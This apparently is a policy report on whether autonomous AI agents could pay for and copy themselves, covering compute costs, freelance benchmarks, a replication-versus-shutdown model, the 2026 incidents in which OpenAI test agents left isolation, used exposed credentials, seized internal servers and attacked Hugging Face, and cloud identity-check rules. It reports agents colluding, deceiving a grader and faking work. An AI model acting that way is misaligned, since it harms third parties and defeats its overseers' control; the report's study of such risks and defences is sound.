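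The cheapest way for an agent to support itself is therefore to buy from a model host. The agent then depends on that host, although it may be able to switch to another host if it uses an open-weight model.

Qu and colleagues expect more efficient models to lower costs and so widen the range of work that an agent can do at a profit. But GPU rental prices haven't fallen steadily. Sarı's median for the H100 group rose 19%, from $1.35 in October 2024 to $1.60 in November 2026. In April 2026 SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* reported a 40% rise in H100 rental prices, and Tunguz, an investor, reported that the price of the newer B200 had risen from $2.31 to $4.95 an hour in six weeks. If a model host passed on a 40% increase in full, the agent's cost for the week would rise from $168 to $235, and it would lose $35. More efficient models can offset such increases by using less hardware for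 the same work.

### What agents earn on freelance projects

The most systematic evidence on agents' ability to earn money comes from *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025), which tests agents on real freelance projects in fields such as design, architecture, audio and data analysis. Each project includes the work that a paid professional delivered. Human reviewers compare the agent's work with the professional's and decide whether a reasonable client would accept it. The automation rate is the share of projects where the agent's work is accepted.

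At first publication, the best agent passed 2.5% of projects. Less than a year later, the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reported the latest published score, 15.8% for Anthropic's Fable 5.

Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)* doesn't report profit, but its figures allow a rough estimate of income. The average project was worth $632.60 and the median $200. If an agent succeeds equally often on cheap and expensive projects, its expected income per attempt is the automation rate times $632.60.

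| Agent | Automation rate | Expected income per attempt | Spending cap per attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manus, at first publication | 2.5% | $16 | $30 |
| GPT-5.5 | 6.25% | $40 | $50 |
| Opus 4.8 | 8.33% | $53 | $50 |
| Fable 5 | 15.8% | $100 | $150 |

Models can spend less than the caps, and the Center for AI Safety set the newer ones so that most projects would finish below them. Fable 5 would break even if it spent an average of $100 per attempt, which seems achievable. The Center for AI Safety also found that models did no worse on projects that had taken people longer, which gives some support to the assumption that successes are evenly spread.

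An agent that profits on average might still run out of money. At a success rate of 15.8%, the chance that the first five attempts all fail is 42%. If each attempt cost $100, the agent would need $500 in reserve to cover those failures, and it would have five dissatisfied clients.

It would help an agent to submit only its good work, but agents are poor at picking it out. The Center for AI Safety built an automated judge that accepted 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, while human reviewers accepted 6.25%. Human reviewers would therefore have rejected at least 65% of the work the judge accepted. In one architecture project, GPT-5.5 used an image generator to fake a picture of a building design, and its actual 3D model was crude.

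The test also gives agents their projects, whereas freelancers have to find clients and win contracts. Scale Labs left out work that requires direct contact with clients. Brand and Burnham (2026) reviewed the index and two similar tests for the research group Epoch AI in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*. They expect AI that improves on such tests to also become more useful in practice, but think the tasks are too well defined and self-contained to show that AI can do a whole job.

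An agent with its own eight GPUs would have to attempt about 22 average projects a week at Fable 5's success rate to cover $2,150 in weekly computing costs. It couldn't run Fable 5 on them because Anthropic hasn't published the model's weights. The Remote Labor Index leaderboard includes no open-weight model.

Qu and colleagues complain that tests rarely measure income and cost together. Two tests partly fill that gap. *Diagon* (2026) describes a simulated labour market for AI agents that subtracts the cost of computing from the quality-adjusted value of each completed task. *Agent Money Benchmark* (2026) gives agents wallets and counts what they spend on data and inference, including on tasks that fail. Agents paid again in 52 of 108 cases when a seller asked for a second payment for data they had already bought, a mistake that an agent with a surplus of $32 a week can't afford to make often.

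### Trials in real markets

Agents have done much worse in trials with real customers than the freelance test might suggest. In April 2026 the technology firm Andon Labs opened a shop in San Francisco managed by Luna, an agent based on Anthropic's Claude. Bloomberg's *An AI Agent Takes Over a Store and Orders Too Many Candles* (2026) reports that Luna chose the products and set the prices. Early reports put the shop's total revenue at only $2,000. Axel Backlund of Andon Labs said that Luna could do each of the basic tasks but might lack the strategic ability to make a profit.

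Luna told Sherwood News that Andon Labs handled all its computing, so even a profitable shop wouldn't have shown that the agent could fund itself. Retail Customer Experience's *Andon launches AI-run store in San Francisco* (2026) describes the shop as a controlled experiment and reports that in an earlier one, people quickly manipulated an agent running a vending machine in the Wall Street Journal's newsroom. An agent that sells to the public needs some resistance to customers who try to talk it into bad deals, and the Remote Labor Index doesn't test that.

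Agents that look for work online have also earned little. The 14-day run that vmxd described earned nothing. Another example is Joey's post, *I Published 35 SEO Blog Articles as an AI Agent*, supposedly written by an agent whose operator had told it to make $1,000 by 30 April. The agent published 35 articles in under 48 hours to attract buyers for products costing $9 to $49. It would have to sell at least 21 of the $49 product to reach its target. Writing the articles was evidently easy, and the agent described its problem as distribution.

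It is also getting harder to earn money from small online jobs. Huxiu's *扒了自由职业平台的数据，我发现普通人赚外快越来越难了* (2026), a Chinese article on freelance platforms, reports that the number of entry-level projects on Upwork fell by 29.3% in the first half of 2026. Upwork's management said AI was reducing demand for contracts of $500 or less, the ones an unknown agent would most plausibly win. The number of contracts for generative AI and creative production rose by 90% in a year, but average income per contract fell by 13%. A 13% fall would cut the $200 weekly income to $174 and leave the hosted agent with $6.

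SmarterArticles' *Your Expertise Is Now a Commodity* (2026) describes a study of 49,610 Upwork freelancers by Auyon Siddiq and Niuniu Zhang of UCLA. The study found that in the kinds of work most exposed to AI, demand fell by about 7% and a freelancer's hourly rate became a better predictor of who got hired. This could help a cheap agent win work, but many agents competing on price would lower their own income. By contrast, OpenAI's *Work at the Frontier*, a November 2026 study with Upwork, finds that AI-related projects have larger budgets and involve more hours. Larger projects are probably better suited to experienced people who use AI than to an agent working alone.

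### The race between copies and shutdowns

To reach the third level, an agent has to satisfy a second condition:

λ_spawn > λ_takedown

The first term is the rate at which new working copies start, and the second is the rate at which others shut copies down. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, reports that scores on simplified tasks related to replication have risen steeply since 2023, but it cautions that models would be unlikely to succeed in real-world conditions.

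The following example uses invented rates. Suppose ten copies are running, each starts a new copy every 10 days on average, and each runs for an average of 20 days before a provider shuts it down. The rates are then 0.1 and 0.05 per copy per day. The expected number of copies after 60 days is:

10 × e^((0.1 − 0.05) × 60) = about 200

| Average time for a copy to start another | Average time before shutdown | Expected copies after 60 days |
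|---|---|---|
| 10 days | 20 days | 200 |
| 10 days | 10 days | 10 |
| 10 days | 5 days | Fewer than 1 |
| 20 days | 20 days | 10 |
| 20 days | 10 days | Fewer than 1 |

Providers can stop the growth by shutting copies down twice as fast or by slowing copying to half its speed with identity checks or waiting times. Doing both almost eliminates the agents within two months. Chance also matters when there are few copies. With the rates in the first row, a single agent's line has a 50% chance of eventually dying out, even though the average number of agents grows.

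The formula assumes that shutdowns are independent, which may be wrong in either direction. Copies at different providers may share one wallet, so freezing it would cut them all off. Qu and colleagues expect early developers to prefer either a shared wallet or a wallet for each copy plus a shared one that collects part of the profit, because both arrangements let the developer make money. Copies with entirely separate wallets would be harder to stop but would pay the developer nothing.

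The first condition also limits the second, because an agent has to pay for its copies. Suppose each new copy needs a week's running costs in advance. An agent that costs $168 a week to run and has a weekly surplus of $32 would need about 37 days to save for one copy. Providers could then prevent growth by shutting down each copy within 37 days on average, which is not a demanding target. With the slower $50 model, the agent could fund a copy in less than three days, so providers would have to shut copies down much faster. Both estimates assume that every copy also earns $200 a week, although the copies would probably compete for the same customers.

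### Prevalence and existence

The second condition matters for Qu and colleagues' claim that central control "affects prevalence, not existence". Their definition requires persistence. If providers keep the takedown rate above the starting rate, agents may appear but will keep dying out, and none will meet the definition for long. The claim is hard to dispute if existence just means that one such agent runs somewhere for a while.

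The best reply is that agents would move to whichever providers are slowest to act. In the invented example, fast shutdowns at nine providers would achieve little if a tenth provider took 40 days to act and had room for every copy. But the copies would then all be at one company and depend on its prices and capacity. That would make them easier to find, and authorities could stop them by acting against that company alone, unless it was in a country that refused to act.

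Qu and colleagues argue that even a few agents could do great harm, comparing them with early malware, botnets (networks of hijacked computers) and blockchains. These comparisons support the opposite view at least as well, since a botnet is powerful because it contains many machines, and a blockchain with few users matters little. A control that kept botnets to a few dozen computers for a few days each would have been a great success. Policy on autonomous agents could reasonably aim to limit their number, the hardware they run on and how long they run. However, a single short-lived agent could be enough to cause harm that needs only one attempt, such as a successful break-in.

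There is less disagreement about what to do than about the theory. Qu and colleagues themselves recommend watching for unusual patterns of automated renting, adding costs for fully automated participants and checking for humans in sensitive settings. These measures all make self-funding agents less common. A charge of $10 a week for each automated account would take almost a third of the $32 surplus, while a business that gets real value from an agent would hardly notice it.

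Cost pressure has two weaknesses as a control. An agent that can't fund itself can still run for as long as a sponsor pays for it, whether for ideological reasons or as an experiment, and many hobbyists can afford $50 to $168 a week. Low margins may also favour crime. Qu and colleagues warn that an agent trying to maximise revenue may discover that spam or fraud pays better than honest work, and they regard training a model to respect the law as a partial safeguard. Higher costs would drive out agents that earn a little honestly before those that earn more by fraud, and wouldn't affect an agent that steals its computing power.

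## Computing power taken from other people's accounts: the incidents of 2026

In July 2026 AI agents used strangers' computers without buying anything or opening an account. OpenAI was testing how well two of its models could break into software. It ran the agents in an isolated environment, without the safeguards that its customers get, and some of their tasks were probably impossible. The agents looked for a way to pass anyway, and reached the internet on 8 July. Between 11 and 13 July they broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, later sent investigators to OpenAI. Its *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that roughly 1,200 agents that should have been isolated had been exchanging messages, and that about 700 of them joined the attack.

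These agents needed a machine outside OpenAI's network that could relay their traffic, run their programs and store their files. They already had enough computing power in the ordinary sense, because the models ran on OpenAI's hardware throughout.

### Four accounts at four services

In an update of 28 July, OpenAI (2026) reported that the agents had used four outside accounts during the incident, each at a different service. The agents used one as a relay and staging point and another to store data, and they only read from the other two. According to OpenAI, the agents had found login details for all four accounts that were already exposed on the internet.

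The relay appears to have been a container, an isolated environment for running programs, that belonged to a customer of the cloud provider Modal. Modal says in a statement that the customer had put an application on the open internet without a login and had built it to run any code that anyone submitted. OpenAI also says, in its technical report of 26 August, that the application required no login, which doesn't seem to fit the earlier description of exposed login details. The agents took full control of the container and attacked Hugging Face from it. Hugging Face calls the container a base for "the entire campaign" in its technical timeline, which Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026) quotes.

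The storage account was at a service that OpenAI calls Organization 1. By 9 July the agents had a publicly exposed credential for the account, and they used it until 13 July to store data, further credentials and programs for the attack.

The agents didn't have to pass a sign-up check, make a purchase or request a quota on either account, because the owners had already done so. At Modal, the barrier between customers did hold. Modal says that the agents never got out of that one container and that no other customer's work was affected.

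OpenAI's agents had done something similar before. On 26 May, during unrelated research, agents found six exposed Hugging Face credentials, and one agent used a credential to run a small relay program on Hugging Face's hosting service. OpenAI has found no connection with the July attack. On 10 July, another agent found 14 more credentials in a single public dataset.

The attack also let them use Hugging Face's own machines. According to OpenAI, they ran code on 41 production servers and started new workloads in two connected clusters. They wanted information that would help them cheat on the test, and nothing in OpenAI's account suggests that they wanted the computing power itself. But an agent looking for somewhere to run could have used those machines.

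The computing power taken from the Modal customer was probably worth very little. Cross put the price of a small server at $10 a month at most, and at that rate five days cost less than $2. A spending alert would have had almost nothing to detect, even though the container was important to the attack.

### Three weeks on a stolen key

METR had lost far more to a thief four months earlier. In a post of 31 August, METR (2026) describes how one of its researchers ran agents in March on a personal server rented from AWS. The server held an API key for METR's account for publicly available AI models. The researcher had built the application with AI-written code, and a bug silently disabled the login, leaving the application open to the internet for several days. An outside attacker found it, got the key from an agent running there and used the key over three weeks. The credits the attacker used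 would have cost about $600,000, but the models' developer had given them to METR for free.

METR doesn't identify the attacker, and nothing in its account suggests that an AI agent stole the key for its own use. The case is still relevant because an agent with the key could have done what the attacker did. At the $1 an hour that MiniMax quotes for its M2.5 model, $600,000 would pay to run nearly 1,200 agents for three weeks. METR doesn't name the developer whose models the thief used, and those models may well cost more.

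The average loss was about $28,600 a day, more than four times what the DN42 operator claimed to have lost in a day. METR gives several reasons for not noticing. Its staff were used to running tests that consume huge amounts of text, and to seeing odd usage-limit errors that often meant nothing. Its internal dashboard didn't show everyone the requests that had run into those limits. METR also wasn't paying for the usage, so it had no budget that would run out and would not receive a bill. METR says there was no way to set a spending limit on this kind of key at the time.

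METR's investigation of the OpenAI incident involved six days at OpenAI's offices and used about $400,000 of free credits. Because a new project at an organisation like METR can cause such a sudden increase in usage, $600,000 of unauthorised use could easily go unnoticed.

A case from February shows the difference when the customer pays. Maruccia reports in *A stolen Gemini API key turned a $180 bill into $82,000* that someone used the Gemini key of three developers in Mexico over two days. Their normal bill was about $180 a month. The thief spent around $41,000 a day, faster than the one at METR, but for a much shorter time. If METR had stopped its thief after two days, it would have lost about $57,000 instead of $600,000. The account is based on a Reddit post by one of the developers. It is weak support for bills as a safeguard, because the developers said that Google had offered them no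 reduction.

### Computing power inside AI developers

The companies that build AI agents have the largest stocks of computing power that agents can reach without paying. Staff share the machines and don't have to enter a card number to start a job. An agent that works for a researcher often has the researcher's permissions.

In February and March 2026, METR studied whether an AI company's own agents could start a "rogue deployment", a set of agents running without human knowledge or permission. For this study, published as the *Frontier Risk Report*, METR had access to internal models and other non-public information from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI. According to a Meetup announcement for a talk by METR's Thomas Broadley, the agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small rogue deployments, but couldn't have avoided human detection indefinitely.

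80,000 Hours' *Landmark new METR report* (2026) gives a rough estimate of how much "small" is. An agent could take about as much computing power as the employee it worked for could use. At Anthropic, where METR researcher David Rein spent three weeks looking for weaknesses, the part of this that wasn't monitored might have been enough to run one copy of an existing frontier model. Developers don't generally publish how much hardware that takes, but if it took the same two eight-GPU machines as Kimi K2, running it would cost about $16,000 a week at AWS's prepaid price. Hardly any agent could earn that much. In one trial that 80,000 Hours describes, Opus 4.7 had four days, $5,000 and instructions to make as much money as possible, and in four runs it made nothing.

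In the report, the agents' motive is ordinary: extra computing power helps with whatever task they have. Developers usually give agents a limited amount for each task, and training rewards them for appearing to finish it. In one test, Opus 4.6 was supposed to use an older model through an account that had no credits left, so it searched the internet for someone offering a free model and used that instead. The substitution was harmless, but an agent with access to a colleague's account might reason the same way.

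Rein estimated that a rogue agent at Anthropic would be caught within a few days, or weeks at most. To last longer, it would have to keep its activity out of cloud logs, billing records and network monitoring, and agents were bad at this. The best internal models did little better than chance at telling 16 effective strategies for avoiding the company's monitoring from 16 ineffective ones. In its progress report for June, METR (2026) also describes agents as much weaker at stealth and strategic judgment than at engineering.

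Those findings concern the models of early 2026, and events at OpenAI that summer provide a partial check on them. On 26 June, agents in an earlier round of the same test gained administrator rights over an internal server that supplied them with software packages. A monitoring tool raised an alert the next day. Staff traced the activity to the test but advised that it didn't need to be stopped. The agents kept using the server so heavily that it failed on 4 July. OpenAI discovered the takeover only then, and shut the server down. Testing resumed on 7 July, and agents were on the internet again a day later. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) lists the June alert among several signs that OpenAI missed or failed to act on.

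On 19 July agents in further test runs took control of one of OpenAI's internal clusters. They used credentials they found there to create load balancers in the company's cloud account, the same kind of resource that the DN42 agent reportedly duplicated. This time an alert about unusual use of machine accounts came the same day, and early on 20 July staff removed six workloads and 22 administrator accounts that the agents had created.

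Rein's estimate of days to weeks fits these dates quite well. The dates are weaker evidence of how well the agents could hide, because the agents seem hardly to have tried to hide from people. OpenAI found that they worked on deceiving the automated grader, but saw little evidence that they tried to mislead human reviewers. An agent that did try might last longer, or its clumsy attempts might draw attention, as agents' attempts did in METR's study.

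### How soon each misuse came to light

The dates below are approximate where the companies haven't published exact ones.

| What was misused | Start | When it was noticed | Who noticed |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's package server | 26 June | Alert after one day; takeover recognised after nine | OpenAI's monitoring tool, then staff investigating an outage |
| Storage account at Organization 1 | 9 July | Within 11 days | OpenAI and Hugging Face, in separate investigations |
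| Modal customer's container | By 12 July | Probably within a week | Hugging Face, while stopping the attack |
| Hugging Face's servers | 11 July | Within five days | Hugging Face's AI-assisted monitoring |
| METR's API key | March | After about three weeks | METR, from usage that matched no test |

No published report mentions the owner of the storage account or the owner of the container noticing anything. The company under attack found the relay, and the company whose agents were responsible found the storage account after an alert about something else. Modal didn't say in its statement when it learned of the misuse. Owners of small accounts have little reason to watch them closely, and a few days of extra traffic may seem minor.

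Hugging Face noticed the attack on its own servers by using a language model to sort through security alerts. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), a combination of several signals revealed the break-in. The attack had run over a weekend, and Hugging Face has since changed its system so that a serious alert reaches a member of staff within minutes on any day. That change would also have been useful at OpenAI, but the alert of 27 June did reach the staff on call, who judged it less serious than it was.

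### Controls that would have helped

Better defaults would not have prevented this, because Modal says that public access without a login is "never the default", and the customer had chosen it for an application meant to run strangers' code. Modal advises such customers to require a login and to let the application connect only to the outside addresses it needs. Restricting connections would have helped more here, because a container that can't reach the rest of the internet is a poor relay. Modal could require this restriction for any application that runs code from anonymous visitors. It would have to allow exceptions for some research services, which would otherwise lose features they need, but it would then know which customers to watch.

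Expiring credentials would have made many of the keys that agents found on the internet useless. SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* recommends them, along with narrow permissions and monitoring of the accounts that software uses. For a stolen key, the most that expiry can save is easy to work out:

loss = average use per day × days until the key expires

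METR would have lost about $200,000 if its key had expired after a week, and less than $29,000 if it had expired after a day. But expiry works only once the attacker has lost access to the place where new keys are kept or made. METR's attacker had lasting access to the server and could probably have collected each new key as it arrived. OpenAI had a similar problem on 19 July, when agents found material left over from the earlier attack and could use it to issue themselves new administrator credentials.

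A cap doesn't have this weakness if it applies to the whole project and a new key doesn't reset it. At the METR thief's average rate of spending, a $5,000 cap would have been reached in a little over four hours. A cap that low wouldn't have been practical for all of METR's work, since one investigation used $400,000, but a single researcher's side project could have had its own key with a low cap. The model developer has to enforce the cap, since a thief with the key can bypass METR's own software. METR has since added spending alerts to its keys where it can. This is an improvement, but staff would still have to believe the spending was wrong before they acted on an alert.

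Developers who give away credits could also issue weekly statements showing what the credits used would have cost. METR got its credits for free, so it had little financial reason to watch them, while the developer was paying for the hardware and had the usage records. A weekly statement might have exposed the theft after one week. It would cost little and wouldn't limit anyone's research.

Inside an AI company, the equivalent of a cap is a limit on how much work an agent may do on one task. OpenAI found that agents were more likely to join the unauthorised message exchange the longer they were allowed to reason. They were also more likely to join when the task was impossible. No model had ever solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, or 22%, but these accounted for 93% of the tasks that agents discussed with each other. Removing the impossible tasks and setting a lower limit on the rest would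 have reduced the misuse and required very little hardware or staff time. But the lower limit would have made the test less informative, because OpenAI wanted to see the most its models could do. Anthropic and OpenAI already require two people to approve access to a model's weights, according to 80,000 Hours, and they could require the same for jobs above a certain size.

None of these limits would have caught the cheap relay at Modal. To catch it, someone has to recognise odd behaviour, such as an application for running test programs that starts sending traffic to many unrelated services, and then tell the other companies involved. Contact between companies was slow in July. Hugging Face announced the attack on the 16th without knowing whose agents were responsible. OpenAI got in touch on the 17th, but only as a customer worried about its own data. The two companies made the connection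 on the 20th, when OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among the files from the storage account. Hugging Face then reported that it had found the same account, and the name of one of OpenAI's servers, in its own investigation.

Earlier contact might have led OpenAI to stop the tests before 19 July, when agents took over the internal cluster, if Hugging Face had already found the server's name. It would have come too late to stop the attack on Hugging Face. METR fared better in May, when someone warned it that hackers were targeting its systems, apparently for money and perhaps for access to advanced models. It switched off nearly all its public services while it investigated, and found no sign that the attackers had reached any private data.

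## Customer checks at cloud providers: the proposals and the US draft rule of 2024

Cloud providers mostly decide how closely to check new customers, and they design their checks mainly to make sure they get paid. Since 2023, researchers and the US government have proposed compulsory know-your-customer (KYC) checks to identify who is training the most powerful AI models and who is using American servers for cyberattacks. Some of the proposals would also have affected AI agents that rent machines, although neither aim has much to do with them.

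### Egan and Heim's proposal

*Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) addressed a gap in US export controls. Since October 2022 the US had restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China, but a Chinese company could still rent the same chips over the internet, and US providers had no duty to verify its identity. Egan and Heim proposed checking any customer whose total use approached the computing power needed to train a leading model of the time, such as GPT-4. They cite an estimate of $50 million for GPT-4's training, so the scheme would have covered only a handful of customers.

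The threshold is a number of operations, which a provider can estimate from its billing records:

operations = number of chips × operations per second per chip × seconds of use

Egan and Heim suggest warnings when a customer reaches 50% and 80% of the threshold. A customer who reached the threshold without passing the check would lose access. In practice the provider would usually know about such a customer much earlier, because an order for thousands of GPUs goes through its sales staff.

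The check resembles the one a bank runs on a corporate client. The provider would record the company's registration, directors and owners, including the owners' dates of birth, home addresses and government identity numbers. It would ask what the computing power was for and watch for use that didn't fit the answer. It would report to the government only customers that matched a high-risk profile, such as those that were on a US export blacklist or couldn't explain where their money came from.

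Egan and Heim argue that the US can control chip rentals more precisely than chip sales. Once a chip has left the country, the US can't take it back or control its use, and a buyer can combine many small purchases into a large cluster. A cloud provider knows how much computing power each customer uses and can stop the service at any time. The government could therefore restrict only large rentals, or change the rule as circumstances changed. A bill introduced in Congress in July 2023 would have banned remote use of controlled chips by anyone in China or Macau. Egan and Heim opposed a blanket ban because US providers would lose Chinese customers to other suppliers.

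The main weakness of any threshold is that customers can split their work to stay below it. US banks must report cash transactions above $10,000 in a day, and some customers responded by breaking up their payments. To detect customers who split work among them, cloud providers would have to compare customer records, which competition law may restrict. A rule may also achieve little without penalties. According to Egan and Heim, few US banks filed the required reports until regulators fined the Bank of Boston $500,000 in 1985.

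In a footnote, Egan and Heim imagine an AI model that behaves like a computer worm and seeks more computing power to copy itself, and they say providers should make sure that their customers are legitimate legal entities. Their threshold wouldn't ensure this, because the model could copy itself many times using far less computing power than went into training GPT-4. But they also suggest combining their scheme with a light identity check on every cloud customer, which could matter for agents.

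### Four roles for a provider

In 2024 Heim, Egan and colleagues expanded the proposal from identity checks to four roles that cloud providers could play in AI regulation. Providers would secure data centres and the models in them against theft, record how much computing power each customer used, verify what customers said about themselves and their work, and enforce the rules by restricting access.

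Verification takes more work from the provider than record-keeping does. A provider keeps records largely as a by-product of billing, and investigators can use them after an incident to find the person or company behind an account. To verify a customer's claim, the provider has to compare it with evidence. For example, if a customer said it had trained several small models rather than one large one, the provider could check whether the customer's pattern of use matched that claim. Heim and colleagues suggest spot checks for less risky work and continuous monitoring for the riskiest.

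Instead of closing an account, a provider could slow the customer down or reduce its number of machines while investigating. That would suit a case like the DN42 agent's, where the operator was honest and might have welcomed a pause. Heim and colleagues also mention disabling a worm-like AI system, though providers could not yet do this without reading customers' code or data.

Like Egan and Heim, they focus on the few customers who train or run the largest models. This keeps the burden low and avoids most privacy problems, because these customers are companies and data protection law mainly protects individuals. An agent on one rented machine is not in that group.

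### The Commerce Department's draft

On 29 January 2024 the US Commerce Department published a proposed rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024). The rule relied on emergency economic powers and two executive orders. In January 2021 President Trump signed Executive Order 13984, which required the department to propose identity checks on foreign customers of US cloud providers. In October 2023 President Biden signed Executive Order 14110, which added reports on large training runs and required providers to make their foreign resellers check customers too.

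The identity programme would have applied regardless of how much computing power a customer used. It would have covered any service on which customers can run software of their choice, including small virtual servers and free trials. Providers would have had to collect each customer's name, address, email address, phone number, means and source of payment, and the IP addresses used to manage the account. They would also have had to verify the identity of foreign customers and of any foreigner who controlled a customer or owned at least 25% of it. Providers could have chosen their own verification methods, provided that these gave them a "reasonable belief" about who the customer was. They would have had to keep the verification records for two years after the customer closed or last used the account.

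Providers would not have had to verify US customers, because the 2021 order concerned foreign attackers. But they would first have had to work out which customers were foreign, and the department itself asked whether the required data would be enough to do that.

The training reports had a narrower scope. A provider would have had to tell the department when a foreign customer used its machines to train a large model that could help with cyberattacks, and to pass on the customer's details. The department planned to set the technical threshold separately. The 2023 order had a provisional threshold of 10^26 operations, roughly five times a common estimate of the computation used to train GPT-4.

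The draft rule would also have let the department restrict or ban accounts linked to particular foreign countries or persons. Violations could have led to civil or criminal penalties.

### Objections and cost estimates

Many of the objections came before the draft, in the 21 comments the Bureau of Industry and Security received on a 2021 notice. Some commenters thought capable attackers would get around identity checks, and others feared that foreign customers would move to providers outside the US. Most wanted the department to weigh the cost to providers against the benefit to national security. In response, the draft let each provider fit its programme to its risks, and offered exemptions to providers with good programmes against abuse.

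This did not satisfy the i2Coalition (2024), an industry group for internet infrastructure companies. It argued that the draft's definition of a cloud product lacked "a coherent and rational scope", that the standards for a risk-based programme were too vague, and that the draft misjudged which companies had access to customer information. It wanted the department to first promote industry programmes against abuse. The complaint about scope has some merit, since the definition also covered proxy services and networks that deliver web pages. But the draft was relevant to agents because of this broad scope, which included servers costing a few dollars a month.

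The department estimated the total cost at between $270,672 and $171.7 million a year. The range is so wide because nobody knew how many companies resold cloud services. For the lower figure, the department assumed that 20 firms would each check 100 new accounts a year, or 2,000 in all. That looks far too low for a market that the department describes as dominated by four large providers. For the upper figure, it assumed 1,837 firms with 1,000 new accounts each, or about 1.8 million in all.

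### After the revocation of January 2025

President Trump revoked the 2023 order, Executive Order 14110, on 20 January 2025. This removed the basis for the draft's training reports and its specific duties for foreign resellers. The 2021 order on identity checks remained in place. A March 2026 presidential notice in the Federal Register extended the national emergency over cyberattacks for another year. It marks the 2023 order as revoked but not the 2021 one. The department therefore still seems to have a basis for the identity programme, but that basis depends on an emergency the president has to renew every year.

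*AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, an entry in AGORA, a database of AI laws and policies, lists the draft as proposed and not enacted, but the entry is based on a copy from March 2025. As of late 2026, it is unclear whether the department still plans to complete the rule. The US rule of November 2026 concerns remote access to AI chips.

Similar measures elsewhere have also focused on large training runs. In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have required operators of large computing clusters to identify any customer using enough computing power to train a model covered by the bill, and to be able to shut down that customer's machines promptly. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that September. The EU's AI Act requires developers to notify the European Commission if training a general-purpose model takes more than 10^25 operations, but it doesn't require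 cloud providers to identify their customers. In 2023 Egan and Heim expected the UK and Japan to be wary of new regulatory burdens, and hoped that an international body like the one for money laundering would eventually set common standards.

### What a provider can observe

All these proposals depend on what a provider can learn without reading its customers' code or data. Heim and colleagues think providers can probably recognise a large training run and estimate its size. The table shows how the same kinds of evidence apply to agents.

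| What the provider sees | What it can suggest | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Chip type, number of chips and hours | The most operations the customer could have run | Whether the customer trained a model at all |
| How the chips are connected, and traffic between them | Whether a large job is training a model or running one | Which model it is |
| Payment method and pattern | Who funds the account, and whether that has changed | Who decided to spend the money |
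| Volume of traffic to other networks | Whether the machine serves many users or contacts many other machines | What the traffic contains |
| Time and source of commands | Whether software is probably sending them | Whether that software is a script or an AI agent |

The last row is the biggest problem for controlling agents. Companies have for years used programs that rent extra servers whenever a website gets busy, and these programs send commands at any hour and faster than a person could type. An agent may send the same commands with the same kind of key, or work slowly enough to resemble a person. The provider also cannot tell an agent whose operator approves each step from one whose operator has forgotten about it.

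Reading the customer's data would be of limited help. The provider might find an AI model and a program that lets it use tools, but thousands of ordinary businesses run the same things. The provider needs to know whether somebody still supervises the agent and will take responsibility for it, which is easier to find out by contacting the account holder than by analysing traffic.

Some providers also sell "confidential computing", which makes it technically impossible for them to look at a customer's data. Heim and colleagues hope that similar techniques will one day let customers prove facts about their work, such as what data they trained on, without revealing anything else. A customer might then prove which model was running on a machine, but this wouldn't show who was directing the model.

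### Three customers

Suppose a foreign firm rents 10,000 H100s for 90 days to train a model. Each chip can perform about 10^15 operations a second, and training might use 40% of that. The total is:

10,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 × 7.8 million seconds = about 3 × 10^25 operations

This is more than the estimate of about 2 × 10^25 for GPT-4, so Egan and Heim's scheme would require a full check. At the median price of $1.60 per GPU-hour in Sarı's index, the order would cost about $35 million, and the provider would have noticed it even without the scheme. Under the 2024 draft, the provider would verify the firm's identity but would not have to report the training run, because it falls below the provisional threshold of 10^26. To reach that threshold in the same 90 days, the firm would need about 32,000 of these chips.

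An agent might rent one machine with eight H100s in its operator's name and run an open-weight model on it. Even at full speed all year, the chips could perform only 2.5 × 10^23 operations. At that rate, the account would trigger Egan and Heim's warning, set at 50% of GPT-4's total, after about 40 years. It would reach GPT-4's total after about 80 years and the 10^26 threshold after about 400.

An agent with no operator could rent the same machine, or rent a $10 server and call a hosted model from it. For the same reason, the threshold would not cover it.

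| Customer | Egan and Heim's threshold | The 2024 draft |
|---|---|---|
| Foreign firm with 10,000 H100s for 90 days | Full check | Identity check; a report only if the run passes the department's threshold |
| Agent with one eight-GPU machine in its operator's name | No check | Identity check on the operator, if foreign |
| Agent with no operator | No check | The provider collects details and verifies them if it treats the customer as foreign |

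A training threshold measures the computing power used to train a new model, but an agent only has to run a model that someone else has already trained. To cover a year's use of one eight-GPU machine, regulators would have to set the threshold about 80 times lower than the GPT-4 level. A threshold that low would also cover a great many ordinary businesses, and it would still miss the agent on the $10 server.

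The draft's identity programme would have done more, because it applied to machines of any size. It wouldn't have stopped the agent with an operator, since the operator would pass the check. But if the agent caused damage, the provider would already have had a verified name for the operator, at least for a foreign one. This might not have helped much in investigating the July attack on Hugging Face, because the agents there used other people's accounts.

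The check could have been a serious obstacle for the agent with no operator. The order of 2021 defines a person as an individual or an entity, and such an agent is neither. It could not truthfully have given a name, an address or a beneficial owner. A US company that sold servers for stablecoins would have had to ask for these details before opening an account, which would have ended the kind of anonymous sales that Conway advertises, at least by US firms. But the draft did not cover foreign subsidiaries of US companies or independent foreign sellers with their own machines, so the agent could have kept looking for a seller that didn't ask for identification. The draft would also have left a gap inside the US, because it required companies to verify only foreign customers.

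### The cost of checking every GPU rental

Closing that gap would mean verifying everyone who rents a GPU, wherever they live and however little they use. The Bureau of Industry and Security estimated that each check would take an employee 20 minutes and cost $39. That is trivial for a large company's order, but it equals the price of about 24 hours on one GPU at $1.60 an hour. A provider that rented a GPU to a student for five hours would take in $8 and spend $39 on the check. The Korean speech project that Google turned down had an expected cost of $35 to $140 a month, so the check could use up the provider's revenue from the first month.

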